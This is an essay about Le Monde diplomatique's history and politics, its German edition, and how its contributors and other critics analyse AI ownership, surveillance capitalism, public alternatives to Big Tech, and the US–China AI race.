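# Le Monde diplomatique on AI, Big Tech and longtermism

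## The newspaper, its politics and its German edition

Le Monde diplomatique is a monthly newspaper from Paris that prints long articles of analysis and opinion, mostly on international politics and economics. It is well to the left of Le Monde, the daily that owns just over half of its shares, and has editions in some two dozen languages. Its contributors treat artificial intelligence more as a question of ownership and power than as a technical matter. They write about the profits of Big Tech (the largest US technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), the rivalry between the United States and China, and the philosophies that circulate in Silicon Valley.

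The newspaper's articles on these subjects were not available, so what follows relies on other people's accounts of them and on works its contributors published elsewhere.

### From a diplomats' journal to a campaigning one

Hubert Beuve-Méry, the founder of Le Monde, started Le Monde diplomatique in May 1954 as a monthly supplement on foreign affairs. Ogassawara (2015), in *Na trilha do Le Monde Diplomatique*, a history of the paper, puts the first print run at 4,000 to 5,000 copies of eight pages. The subtitle was "Journal of consular and diplomatic circles", and the early issues included reports on embassy parties. Le Monde's foreign correspondents wrote most of the articles, and Le Monde's editors had to approve the editorial.

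The paper's turn to the left began with an office quarrel. In 1972 Claude Julien, the head of Le Monde's foreign desk, called his editor-in-chief a "zozo" (roughly, a simpleton) at a meeting and had to take a year's leave. When he came back in 1973, his old job was gone and he was given the small monthly instead, which some at the time saw as a way of sidelining him. Harvey's *L'internationalisation du Monde diplomatique* (2009) describes how Julien changed the monthly, drawing on interviews with about 70 of its journalists and contributors and a six-week internship in its newsroom. Julien replaced Le Monde's correspondents with outside authors, many of them academics and many from the countries they wrote about. This was partly to save money, since professors had salaries and were used to publishing for free. The change also freed the monthly from the daily's foreign desk and let Julien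 pick authors who shared his sympathy for the newly independent countries of Africa and Asia. According to Ogassawara, the print run rose from about 50,000 in the 1970s to 150,000 by 1990.

Julien's successor, Ignacio Ramonet, made neoliberalism the paper's main target for the next two decades. He opposed the doctrine that markets should decide as much as possible and governments as little as possible. In a January 1995 editorial he called it *la pensée unique*, the only permitted way of thinking. In another, in December 1997, he proposed a 0.1% tax on international financial transactions, an idea from the American economist James Tobin, and estimated that it would raise about $166 billion. That editorial led to the creation of ATTAC, a campaign group that Ramonet and his colleague Bernard Cassen led and that soon had branches in many countries. Tobin kept his distance and told Cassen by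 telephone that he was no revolutionary. Cassen also helped plan the first World Social Forum, which brought some 20,000 opponents of neoliberal globalisation to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2001.

The paper's closeness to the movement hurt it. Sales of the French edition fell from a peak of 240,226 in 2003 to 166,853 by 2007, a decline that Ogassawara connects with the fading of the movement and of ATTAC. In 2006 ATTAC's French branch fell into a dispute over alleged fraud in an internal election, which a court later called probable but far from proven. Two of the paper's senior editors, Alain Gresh and Dominique Vidal, gave up their posts in protest at Ramonet's and Cassen's part in the struggle for control of ATTAC, but stayed on as journalists.

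The monthly became formally independent of Le Monde in 1996, when it was made a separate company. Le Monde kept 51% of the shares. A readers' association, Les Amis du Monde diplomatique, took 25% and the staff's association 24%, with the help of 5 million francs from Gunter Holzmann, a refugee from Nazi Germany who lived in Bolivia and had read the paper for years. Ramonet published the same split in December 2001, and the division into 51% and 49% still stood in 2018. Le Monde has less influence on the paper's line than its majority stake suggests, because the staff nominate the director and the readers' association has to agree before Le Monde gives its view. In 2007 the readers' association rejected a candidate proposed by Le Monde's director, and the post went to Serge Halimi, who had the unanimous support of both associations.

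Counts of the foreign editions vary with the year and probably with the method. Ogassawara reports more than 40 in February 2013. The most recent count, from 2023, is 33 editions, nine of them online only, in 24 languages. The French edition's circulation was 179,943 in 2020. The German edition's anniversary issue, *Jubiläumsausgabe* (2020), put worldwide circulation at around 650,000.

### Media criticism and American power

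Halimi edited the paper from 2008 until Benoît Bréville succeeded him. He explained the origins of its media criticism in a July 2012 conversation (Halimi and Larrazet, *At the Crossroads of Media, Media Critique, and the Critique of Media*). He was a student at Berkeley when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in the autumn of 1990 he sent the paper an article that praised the American debate about going to war as richer than the French one. After the bombing began in January 1991, as he recalls it, the opposing voices vanished from the news. His next article criticized NBC anchorman Tom Brokaw for nationalistic coverage and pointed out that NBC belonged to General Electric, which supplied arms to the Pentagon. Back in France, he thought he saw the same thing in peacetime, with many newspapers expressing one opinion during the 1992 referendum on the Maastricht treaty. His book on the subject, *Les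 Nouveaux Chiens de garde* (The New Watchdogs, 1997), sold up to 300,000 copies.

The method in these pieces is to find out who owns an institution and what the owner sells, then compare this with what the institution's public voices treat as obvious. It is simple enough to apply to other industries. For AI, it means examining the companies that build the models and their investors, and treating their talk of progress or danger as something to be explained by their interests. Evgeny Morozov and Shoshana Zuboff, both prominent critics of the technology industry, have written for the paper. By 2009 it also had an editor for computing, technology and copyright, who according to Harvey was the only editor not responsible for a region of the world.

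The Brokaw example shows a gap in the method. General Electric's weapons sales gave it a motive to like a certain kind of war coverage, but they don't show that anyone at the company influenced a broadcast, still less that what Brokaw told his viewers was false. Halimi later put less weight on individuals. He told Larrazet that the structure of lasting interests is what counts, and that two decades of naming journalists had changed their behaviour very little, though he thought it had made the public harder to fool. This version is more plausible because it needs no hidden instructions. But it still can't settle whether a claim is true, since a company's claim about what AI can do may be both convenient for the company and correct.

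The paper also inherited an opposition to American power. Julien had studied in Indiana and published *L'empire américain* in 1968; Halimi took his doctorate at Berkeley. Halimi says that in the 1980s, as Le Monde warmed to economic liberalism, the monthly took Ronald Reagan's policies as "a form of anti-model". An editor with this background would find the AI industry familiar, since its largest firms are American and its spokesmen ask for public support so that the United States can stay ahead of China. The paper would probably be quick to see American interests in the AI race and slower to ask what would happen if the warnings about China, or about the technology, were right.

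### What critics hold against it

The oldest complaint about the paper is that it is anti-American. The journalist Mark Hunter made a version of this complaint in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2003, when he described the paper's central idea as a wish to keep what was happening in the United States from happening in France. Harvey asked American contributors about the charge, and none accepted it. One answered that disliking the Montparnasse tower doesn't make anyone an enemy of architecture, and that the paper's detractors cannot tell a government from a people.

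That reply is fair as far as it goes, but Harvey also interviewed a French specialist on the Middle East who said that an editor had rewritten his article to make it more critical of the United States, and that it was difficult to publish anything neutral in tone on the subject. This is only one contributor's account, but it fits Harvey's broader view that the Americans who write for the paper belong to a small and radical part of American opinion, and that their nationality gives some cover to criticism that most of their compatriots would not recognise.

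A more serious accusation is that the paper's coverage of Israel is antisemitic. The philosopher Alain Finkielkraut claimed in the magazine Le Point in 2003 that the paper regarded all Zionists as dogs and almost all Jews as Zionists. The paper has long had Israeli journalists, especially Amnon Kapeliouk, write about Israeli policy. Harvey notes that this gives its criticism some legitimacy but does not protect it from the charge of antisemitism. Neither Finkielkraut's polemical claim nor the choice of authors is enough to judge the coverage without reading it.

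The evidence on pluralism is better because it comes from the editors themselves. One of them told Harvey that the paper looks for authors who are both competent and politically committed, and that one quality without the other is not enough. Each editor recruits through friends, colleagues and fellow activists. Foreign authors write about half of every issue, and Harvey concludes that they reduce the French bias but add little variety of opinion. In 2003 Jean-Marie Colombani, then the director of Le Monde, called the monthly a newspaper of opinion, in the singular, and his own a newspaper of opinions. A year earlier he had warned that journalists who take part in activism endanger their independence.

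The paper's editors don't really deny any of this, but they argue that the rest of the press is less plural. Ramonet argued that Le Monde's plan to list on the stock exchange was the greater danger to independence, and Halimi uses the Gulf War and Maastricht to argue that many newspapers can still all take the same position. If he is right, someone who reads the monthly alongside a mainstream daily gets more variety than someone who reads two dailies. This doesn't help someone who reads only the monthly, and it means that an article in it is better evidence of how strong the case against something is than of whether that case outweighs the case for it.

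Critics also object to the tone. In 2006 the sociologist Didier Lapeyronnie described a "radical academicism", a habit among comfortable university radicals of asking who is truly radical instead of what is true. Larrazet notes that Halimi has been given this label too. Halimi embraces the word "radical". When people object that he attacks individuals by name, he replies that nobody minds when economic journalists name Bill Gates. He refuses to meet the journalists he writes about because knowing them would make him go easy on them. This protects his freedom, but he loses the chance to hear their side. In 2017 the writer Bernard-Henri Lévy called the paper typical of a French brand of populism in *The Shame of Le Monde diplomatique*, published by Project Syndicate. Lévy was hardly a neutral judge, because since 1997 Halimi had been ridiculing the attention the French press gives him.

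Some of the paper's critics still write for it. A journalist who covers Africa told Harvey that he had objections to the paper, but that articles on Africa are very hard to sell and Le Monde diplomatique prints some in every issue.

### The German edition

German readers get the paper through the taz, a left-wing Berlin daily owned by a cooperative of its readers. The 2020 anniversary issue gives two accounts of how the German edition began. A note near the imprint traces it to an initiative of the taz cooperative in 1994. Thomas Schmid, then on the taz board, remembers it starting at a board meeting on 21 January 1995. He had come straight from Rome with a copy of the Italian daily il manifesto, which had an Italian edition of Le Monde diplomatique inside, and the taz's managing director, Karl-Heinz Ruch, suggested within seconds that they do the same. Schmid estimates that at most three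 people at the taz regularly read the French paper then.

When Schmid wrote to Paris, Ramonet told him that the Zurich weekly WOZ had asked first. WOZ had been working on the plan in secret for more than half a year and was not pleased. Work on a German-language edition had therefore begun in 1994, but according to Schmid it began in Zurich. The two papers failed to agree on a joint company, Paris drew up two contracts, and the papers settled their dispute in March. The first issue came out in Zurich on 11 May 1995 and in Berlin a day later. The Berlin office has translated and edited the edition ever since.

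*Die deutsche Ausgabe von Le Monde diplomatique zwischen national und international* (Bolz 2016) describes the German edition as a cross between the French paper and the taz. The edition leaves out some of the French articles and adds its own. Readers have always been able to get it inside the taz, or separately by subscription and at newsstands. In a survey of its readers in autumn 2020, which about a fifth of those approached answered, more than three quarters of respondents had a university degree or a doctorate.

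The German edition's circulation seems to have fallen by almost half in the winter of 2025. In early 2020 it was 74,130 printed copies, the most of any edition after the French. An early version of Le Monde diplomatique's *Mediadaten 2026*, a brochure for advertisers, lists 59,025 copies in Germany for the second quarter of 2025, close to the 60,025 of late 2023. A later version, *Mediadaten 2026* (2026), lists 32,000 for January 2026. Neither version explains the drop, but the likely reason is that the monthly no longer comes with the printed taz. The early version describes it as a supplement "in the taz", the later one as a supplement "in the digital taz". New issues of the monthly appear on Thursdays, and the taz stopped printing on weekdays in October 2025.

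The two numbers therefore probably measure different things. The higher one comes from IVW, the body that audits newspaper circulation in Germany, and dates from a time when the monthly was distributed with the printed daily. The lower one is a round figure with no auditor named, and it seems to be the number of remaining paper copies. Both versions of the brochure give 28,000 as the number of loose inserts advertisers need to supply for a full run, which suggests the publisher was already planning for a print run of about that size while 59,025 was still the official figure.

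The lost weekday print run can explain only part of the gap of about 27,000 between the two figures, since the daily junge Welt reports that the taz's print subscriptions had dropped below 15,000 by October 2025. Digital subscriptions that the older count may have included could account for much of the rest, and some of it may be a real loss of readers, so the figures don't show that half the German readership left within six months. It is also unclear how many copies are still distributed with the printed taz. A taz headline of 1 November 2025 promised that the monthly would remain part of the newspaper "digital and printed", and the Greek news site Parapolitika reported that the weekend edition, which the taz still prints, would carry it once a month. The Swiss edition, which WOZ distributes, adds another 19,730 copies, according to a 2024 count.

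The Berlin office also publishes a themed issue twice a year, with selected articles from the paper and new reporting. The brochure lists issue 40, "Bots, AI und Techmilliarden" (bots, AI and tech billions), for 24 November 2026, with the subtitle "Power and politics in the age of AI".

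## Who owns AI and what it is built for

In January 2019 Le Monde diplomatique gave part of its front page to Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. Her subject was what she calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies use people's personal data to predict their behaviour and profit from the predictions. Evgeny Morozov, who wrote for the paper in 2023 about a new cold war over AI, thinks the problem is capitalism itself and looks first at the investors. A third version of the critique comes from X-Alternative, a French association of engineers and scientists whose report on AI the paper covered in November 2024. These critics all think a few companies have too much control over AI, but they disagree about why that is bad, and so about whether to restrain the companies by law, take over what they own, or build something else.

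### From personal data to a prediction for sale

Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how companies such as Google make money from data about people's behaviour. A search engine needs the words someone typed, and it works better with a record of which result they chose. But the company collects much more data than its service needs, and Zuboff calls the excess "behavioural surplus". Machine-learning systems use this surplus to estimate what each person will probably do next, such as whether they will click on a certain advertisement. The company sells these estimates, usually by charging advertisers to reach the people most likely to respond.

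In a passage of her article that appears in *Une autre IA est-elle possible ?*, an analysis by the Belgian cooperative Smart, Zuboff describes users as suppliers of raw material, Google's AI systems as the factory, and predictions as the product, which other businesses buy. She rejects the claim, often made by critics of free online services, that the user is the product. The distinction matters in practice because users might escape being the product by paying for the service, but a company can go on extracting data from customers who pay.

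The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes Go365, a health app for teachers in West Virginia. Teachers who had not earned 3,000 points by the end of the year faced a $25 monthly charge and higher deductibles. Anger about the scheme helped start a teachers' strike, although the scheme had become voluntary by then. The case shows how hard it is to refuse data collection when it comes with the job. It illustrates the rest of Zuboff's process less well, because the scheme put pressure on the teachers directly, whether or not anyone bought predictions about them.

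Chatbots have taken the first step further. Smart points out that people use them for drafting private letters, legal advice and companionship, and so reveal much more than they used to type into a search box. The analysis also extends Zuboff's idea of extraction to the books and pictures that companies train their models on, to minerals and electricity, and to the tens of millions of poorly paid workers who label data and clean up what the models produce. This broadens the criticism but also changes it, because a miner's complaint about wages or a writer's about copyright would still be valid if no company predicted anyone's behaviour.

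Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, argues that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation hidden behind technology, and that democracies can therefore restrict it by law or even ban it. Privacy laws have had discouraging results so far. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, notes that the EU's data protection regulation of 2016 and California's privacy act of 2018 made organisations everywhere adjust their newsletter sign-ups, while the big data companies carried on as before. But those laws mostly regulate how companies may collect and use data and leave the trade itself legal, so their failure to stop it is weak evidence of what a ban would do.

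### Where the money comes from

Investment, as well as data, helps explain why these companies grew so large. Morozov (2018), in *Silicon Valley oder die Zukunft des digitalen Kapitalismus*, the text of a talk in Berlin, traces their growth to the early 1970s, when profits fell and investors turned from production to finance. Decades later, pension funds and state investment funds still wanted higher returns than most of the economy could offer, so they put money into technology. This money let Uber keep its fares low while losing about a billion dollars a year in North America. Two of its investors, Saudi Arabia and Goldman Sachs, were in effect paying part of every fare in the hope that Uber would drive out its competitors.

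Advertisers did something similar for search, maps and email, which households and governments could use for free. Morozov thought this could not last, because a good ad blocker or a global economic slowdown could cut off the money. He expected the companies to use the data they had gathered to build AI services and charge for them. When Google asks people to pick out the cars in a photograph to prove they aren't robots, their answers also train its software to recognise cars. Amazon was already charging businesses a small fee per picture for this kind of image recognition.

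Morozov worried mainly about public services. Google had agreed to help Britain's National Health Service detect kidney disease early, and would charge nothing for the first years. The offer was attractive because the health service was short of money. Morozov argued that once hospitals depended on the system, Google would start charging for it, and the health service would have to pay because it had let its own abilities lapse.

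The forecast that AI companies would charge for their services has held up well. By late 2024 OpenAI was selling its models to companies, and a contributor to a Boston Review forum on AI named the accounting firm PwC as OpenAI's largest business customer. However, *Trust Issues* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) reports that Mark Zuckerberg expects Meta to make money from AI through advertising as well as fees.

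### Surveillance, or capitalism as such

Morozov reviewed Zuboff's book for The Baffler, an American left-wing magazine, in February 2019. He opened by calling her early articles "remarkably prescient" (reproduced in RealClearBooks' *Capitalism's New Clothes*, 2019). The subtitle states the objection that she emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism (given in full in getAbstract's *Capitalism's New Clothes*).

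If a law banned the sale of predictions about people's behaviour and companies obeyed it, most of what Zuboff objects to would be gone. But in the hospital example, Google could still sell the health service a diagnostic system that the service could no longer do without. Morozov's account covers this case, unlike Zuboff's, and also fits companies that earn their money from subscriptions, including much of the AI industry. Zuboff's account still describes the advertising businesses of Google and Meta better, and it identifies a practice that a parliament could define and prohibit. If the fault is capitalism, as Morozov argues, it is much harder to say what reform would be enough.

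In 2018 Morozov proposed a different system of ownership for data and the AI services that run on them. He wanted national AI strategies and much closer control of the contracts that cities and public agencies sign with tech companies. He thought privacy rules and bans on particular services were too modest. But he did not say exactly who should own the data, or how a public owner would turn them into services that a hospital would choose over Google's.

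### A different kind of AI

Six years later, Morozov went further in "The AI We Deserve", which Boston Review (2024) published with replies. He argues that the interests behind AI also shaped the idea of intelligence it tries to reproduce. Early researchers treated intelligence as the pursuit of a set goal. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program supported by the RAND Corporation, looked for ways to reach a clearly defined end and worked best when the rules stayed fixed. This suited the research's military and corporate funders, whom Morozov calls the "Efficiency Lobby". He cites John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was openly glad that military funding had spared the field from having to persuade other scientists.

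Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm imagined a Stone Age man who wanders about with nothing particular in mind, notices a stone that would make a good spearhead, and only then decides to make a spear. Morozov calls this ability to find purposes in one's surroundings "ecological reason". He thinks no machine could have it, though a machine might help people use it.

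He grants that current AI is useful. He can't program, but in less than an afternoon he built an app that combines three AI services to write him stories around the words he keeps forgetting. It produced sixty stories, with hours of audio in six languages, in fifteen minutes. But he dislikes how the companies sell these services. One of them cost $99 a month. OpenAI charges him even for being told that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, and it has no reason to encourage him to reuse an answer that someone else has already received. Thousands of people are probably building similar apps on their own and paying for the same work.

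This is the best part of the essay because it traces a specific kind of waste to a specific incentive. The incentive may be weaker than he thinks, since a rival company could win customers by reusing answers and charging less. But no company gains much from getting language learners to pool their work so that they need fewer queries, and public libraries exist for a similar reason.

Morozov's historical argument is less convincing. He himself quotes an AI researcher who wrote in 1997 that if the field had been a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Morozov asks why so few radical ideas came out of this freedom. The question is fair, but we would also expect few radical ideas if goal-directed programs were just the first kind anyone knew how to build.

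Boston Review printed eight replies, including one by Terry Winograd, a computer scientist whose work the essay discusses at length. Schneier and Sanders accept much of what Morozov writes about corporate control but reject his argument about goals. They write that solving problems is useful, as Morozov shows by using AI to learn languages. They compare AI with the internet, which began as a military project and later served quite different purposes. Their main concern is that companies decide in secret how to train the models and which values to build in, so users have no good reason to trust them.

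Morozov was already learning languages when he noticed a feature in one service and wondered whether he could link it to the others, and he noticed it because it was useful for learning languages. He could answer that he had no problem in mind when he started, but his example suggests that wandering and goal-seeking are hard to separate. He half concedes this when he suggests that purposeful action may grow out of such chance discoveries. Schneier and Sanders seem right that the example gives no argument against building machines that pursue goals. Morozov's complaint about who collects the fees doesn't depend on such an argument.

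X-Alternative's report on AI makes eight proposals for a new scientific, industrial and social policy and looks for other paths for AI in France and Europe. Young computer scientists, industry veterans and philosophers of technology worked on it. ICP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), the Catholic Institute of Paris's announcement of an event about the report, describes AI as an assembly of statistical methods, data sets, computing power and ideologies. This definition is useful because someone could change one ingredient and keep the others. For example, a public laboratory might train a standard language model on data it has a right to use, or a city might run a commercial model on its own computers.

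The speakers at the event wanted different things. Patrick Pérez directs Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris that does open research on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. The philosopher Anne Alombert would rather leave generative AI alone. According to Smart, she thinks it is harmful and sees no point in competing with the tech giants that develop it. Hugues Bersini, who directs an AI laboratory in Brussels, tells his students to go back to simpler algorithms that people can understand and control, but most of the students use generative models anyway.

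Alombert blames the near-monopoly owners of digital technology, who develop it towards automation, rather than the technology itself. She favours tools like Pol.is, which lets people propose answers to a public question and vote on one another's proposals, then highlights those that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Public consultations in Taiwan have used it. Pol.is is a good example of software with a different purpose, but it can't summarise a patient's records or write a program, so it leaves most of the AI market to the companies.

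### Who would pay for the alternative

Schneier and Sanders want governments and civil society to build AI models as public infrastructure. They point to BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration trained on public computers, and to SEA-LION, which Singapore's government built for the languages of Southeast Asia. These projects show that a public body can produce a language model, but it may not be able to keep up with the largest companies. Boston Review's *The Plot Against Finance*, another contribution to the forum, says that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reported $106 billion in capital expenditure on AI infrastructure in 2024. If a public model lagged far behind the corporate ones, few people would use it, even though it would be more open.

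The AI Now Institute, a research group whose directors also replied to Morozov, argues that even a public programme is likely to end up paying private companies, because they have most of the computers and most of the experts. The pilot for the US National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers access to computing power, includes AI companies as partners. A government can own a model and still rent everything the model needs. One therefore has to ask separately whether the data, the chips, the electricity and the staff are public or private.

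*The Plot Against Finance* draws the more drastic conclusion that critics should go after the money first. It proposes heavy taxes on technology investors' paper gains and a National Investment Authority, an idea from the law professor Saule Omarova, to invest public money in public projects. It would also undo a 1979 rule change that let pension funds invest more in venture capital. Such investment grew from $100–200 million in the 1970s to $4 billion by the end of the 1980s. At its most ambitious, the plan would have the state seize computing infrastructure and either shut it down or run it to push private firms out of business. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to defeat Silicon Valley, Wall Street, the oil companies and the defence industry at the same time. Still, it addresses how to pay for a public alternative, a problem the essay mostly passes over.

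Morozov has since disagreed with Aaron Benanav, another critic on the left, over who should direct such investment. Benanav's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, argues for democratic control. Benanav reads Morozov as saying that nobody can know in advance what AI is for, so people must find out by experimenting and cannot decide its purposes collectively beforehand. Morozov replied in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, also in The Ideas Letter, that Benanav's own scheme includes a "Free Sector", where groups can try things without justifying them first, and that Benanav had left it out of his response. Each seems to need part of the other's approach, because a board that funds only agreed purposes would have turned down many useful inventions, but training a large model costs so much that somebody has to decide which experiments to pay for.

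### Does the critique need AI to be weak?

Some critics doubt that AI can do much. Morozov claimed in 2023 that it was neither artificial nor intelligent. In 2024 a contributor to the Boston Review forum called its abilities "fairly prosaic and mundane" and thought that talk of a wiser, more powerful intelligence was propping up share prices. The term itself has long been suspect in France. Alombert recalls in La Vie des idées (2025) that the philosopher Georges Canguilhem objected to phrases like "artificial brain" because they turned a scientific model into propaganda and hid the people who make the decisions.

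Two mathematical results from late 2026 have settled part of the dispute over whether AI is intelligent. It is difficult to see what "not intelligent" could still mean if it describes systems that can do this work. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which approximate answers computers can find efficiently. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. On December 2 Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

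Morozov had already partly changed his view by 2024. In the Boston Review essay he writes that the people selling AI "do have a point", and that critics who once enjoyed explaining why it would never succeed are now in trouble. He still makes a narrower claim, that a machine's answers to an inkblot test would be hollow because it has not grown up among people. A proof doesn't refute that, since mathematics has clear goals and strict rules, and he always expected machines to handle that kind of task. But he also lists originality among the abilities that goal-seeking leaves out, and a new construction in a proof is original by any ordinary standard.

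The other half of the slogan, "not artificial", is more accurate, because the models still learn from what people have written, and people still label data and correct the results. A model's ability to produce a proof doesn't make those people less necessary or better paid.

Morozov also makes an argument meant to hold however capable AI becomes. He writes that a technology that can carry out almost any task for a price is nothing new, because the market already does that. Anyone who wanted a shopping list as a Shakespearean sonnet could have found someone to write it. The argument works for sonnets, but nobody could have bought a solution to the invariant subspace problem, because nobody knew how to solve it. If AI can do things that no one could sell before, then giving it up or slowing it down means losing or delaying those things, which the comparison with markets leaves out.

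The argument about ownership is now stronger. The model that found the counterexample was internal to Anthropic, so the company could decide what to try it on and when to announce the result. Ownership would matter little if AI were a fad, but the more AI can do, the more a hospital or university loses when it has no say over price and access, as Morozov feared for the National Health Service. The published proofs benefit the public because anyone can use them for free, but publishing them doesn't give anyone else the model that produced them.

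The claim that personal data are the key to AI is weaker. In 2018 Morozov thought that whoever had the most data would have the best AI, and Zuboff's account also begins with data about users. But a computer can check a formal proof without any data about how people behave, and a model can learn from such checks. Taking personal data away from the companies would protect people's privacy and weaken the advertising business. It probably wouldn't do much to reduce the companies' control over the most capable systems, which depend more on computing power and skilled researchers.

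Whether AI is a bubble is a separate question from whether the technology is weak. Railways changed the world and still ruined many of their investors, and Benanav recalls that electricity and the internet also came with speculative booms and crashes. Investors in AI may lose a lot of money even though the proofs are correct. But the critics can no longer assume that the systems will turn out to be useless once the money runs out.

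Following Bersini's advice to return to simpler algorithms now means giving up more than it once did. He worried that generative models are opaque and unreliable and use too much energy. In mathematics, a formal proof checker deals with the unreliability, since it accepts a correct proof whatever produced it, but no such checker exists for a legal opinion or a diagnosis. His advice may therefore still be sound for a court or clinic that needs to explain its decisions, but a research institute that followed it would give up results it could not get otherwise.

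## The AI race between the United States and China

A common objection to slowing AI down, or taking it out of private hands, is that China would then get ahead. Morozov wrote about this rivalry in "AI: the key battleground for Cold War 2.0?" (Le Monde diplomatique, May 2023), and Sadowski and Ongweso devoted an episode of their podcast, This Machine Kills, to the article. By their account, Morozov traces the AI race to the Cold War and means this literally, since many of the same people and institutions still hold power. They say the idea of America versus China is kept alive by the networks of Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who was the first head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund. The hosts call the interests behind the race "military neoliberalism", which presumably means that the state pays for military strength but leaves private companies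 to build it and profit from it.

Morozov had made parts of this argument five years earlier, in a public interview with a Financial Times editor. *Understanding AI as a Business Model and the Prize in Global Competition* (Morozov and Thornhill, 2018) began with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Morozov agreed "to a large extent". He expected schools, transport and health care to depend on AI, so that whoever owned it could set the rules for everyone else. He also thought people would learn more about AI by comparing what Alibaba and Amazon sell than by debating its effect on humanity.

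### Who gains from calling it a race

These accounts, together with the work of other critics of the race, suggest an argument in four steps:

1. AI companies and their investors do better when officials see AI as a race against China than when they see it as an ordinary industry.
2. In a race the state has to keep up, so it pays for research, computers and military contracts that investors would otherwise have to risk their own money on.
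3. Any rule that costs the companies money, from a privacy law to the break-up of a monopoly, looks like help for China, so legislators leave the companies alone.
4. Governments should therefore treat talk of a race as a claim by interested parties, and should not let it decide what they regulate or pay for.

Morozov's best evidence in 2018 was a passage in the notes Mark Zuckerberg took to his congressional testimony that year. The passage, caught by photographers, warned that cracking down on Facebook would benefit China. Morozov concluded that Washington would do nothing about the company, for geopolitical advantage rather than out of weakness. The notes show that Facebook had the argument ready, but not that it persuaded anyone. Congress had also done little about Facebook in earlier years, when hardly anyone brought up China.

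The legal scholar Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, writes that American technology companies still present themselves as indispensable against China, which makes legislators reluctant to restrain them. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that the race also helps companies avoid safety checks on what they sell to the military.

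Some people have made fortunes from the same story. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a treatise that compared Silicon Valley's work to the race for the atomic bomb. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) recalls that he went on to run a $45 billion AI hedge fund, which collapsed in July 2026. He stood to gain financially if people believed him, but someone who sincerely expected superhuman AI would have invested in the same way.

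Investors' money also crosses the borders that supposedly separate the rivals. In 2018 Morozov pointed to SoftBank, a Japanese company whose technology fund of almost $100 billion came mostly from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. SoftBank was buying important robotics and AI companies, and he could not tell which state it represented.

### Whether the rivalry would exist anyway

He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed what academics and policy experts have written for and against the idea. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase "AI cold war" and kept 62 publications, none later than 2024. They also included major policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They trace the phrase to a Wired article of October 2018, so Morozov was joining a discussion already years old.

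The search term probably biases the sample towards critics. An analyst who regards China as a dangerous rival can write about "strategic competition" without using the words "AI cold war", but a critic of the idea has to name it. The review is therefore more reliable as a guide to which arguments exist than to how many experts hold them.

People who take the rivalry seriously point out that most AI has military as well as civilian uses, and that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are. China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts describe such capabilities as "a focal point in major power competition". In 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that the United States might take its superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did when the aircraft carrier arrived. On this view, an American government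 with no technology lobby would still fund military AI, because it could not risk finding out too late that China was ahead. According to Bradford, the Chinese Communist Party has likewise said that losing the AI race would gravely threaten China's security.

The review supports Morozov's account of who profits. It cites Pentagon contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and an AI Now Institute timeline of how opponents of antitrust and privacy rules have used the race. Schmidt is its main example of someone with interests on both sides. He chaired a national commission on AI whose 2021 report stressed the threat from China, and the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that he was meanwhile seeking connections and investments in the Chinese AI industry. Readers of the commission's report had good reason to want to know this. It doesn't make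 his warnings insincere, since an investor can believe that China is a military threat and still see good investments there.

There is less evidence about motives. Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova, whose data the review uses, only ask whether some of the cold war talk is meant to disrupt regulation, and they accept that some of it rests on genuine security concerns.

China is a harder case for Morozov. In the United States, companies have done much to turn AI into a security issue, but in China the central government does this to get local authorities, businesses and the public to act. Jinghan Zeng, whose work He and Heeks rely on here, thinks the Chinese government is partly reacting to the United States and that each side reinforces the other's behaviour. If so, American companies may have helped to create the threat they warn about. That would affect who is to blame, but officials would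 still have to respond to the Chinese programme now.

He and Heeks also object to the view that only the two superpowers matter in AI, which Morozov shared in 2018. When Thornhill asked how the rest of the world would cope, Morozov answered, "It doesn't." The review counters that European firms held about as many AI patents as Chinese ones, and that South Korea is trying to build its own AI technology, from chips to models. The two superpowers also look less evenly matched than the phrase "cold war" suggests. By the figures Bradford uses, American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10%.

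### Chinese models catch up

Critics of the race used to make a simpler argument, that China was too far behind to be a threat. By one count in the review, the United States had 61 notable machine-learning models and China had 15. Several American China experts compared the alarm to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when officials based policy on a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

Later events have weakened that reply. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the leading American ones. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. China now leads in open-weight models, and Bradford reports that Chinese companies supply the basis for more applications worldwide than their American rivals do. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, but a gap that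 small shows that the competition is real and not an invention of lobbyists.

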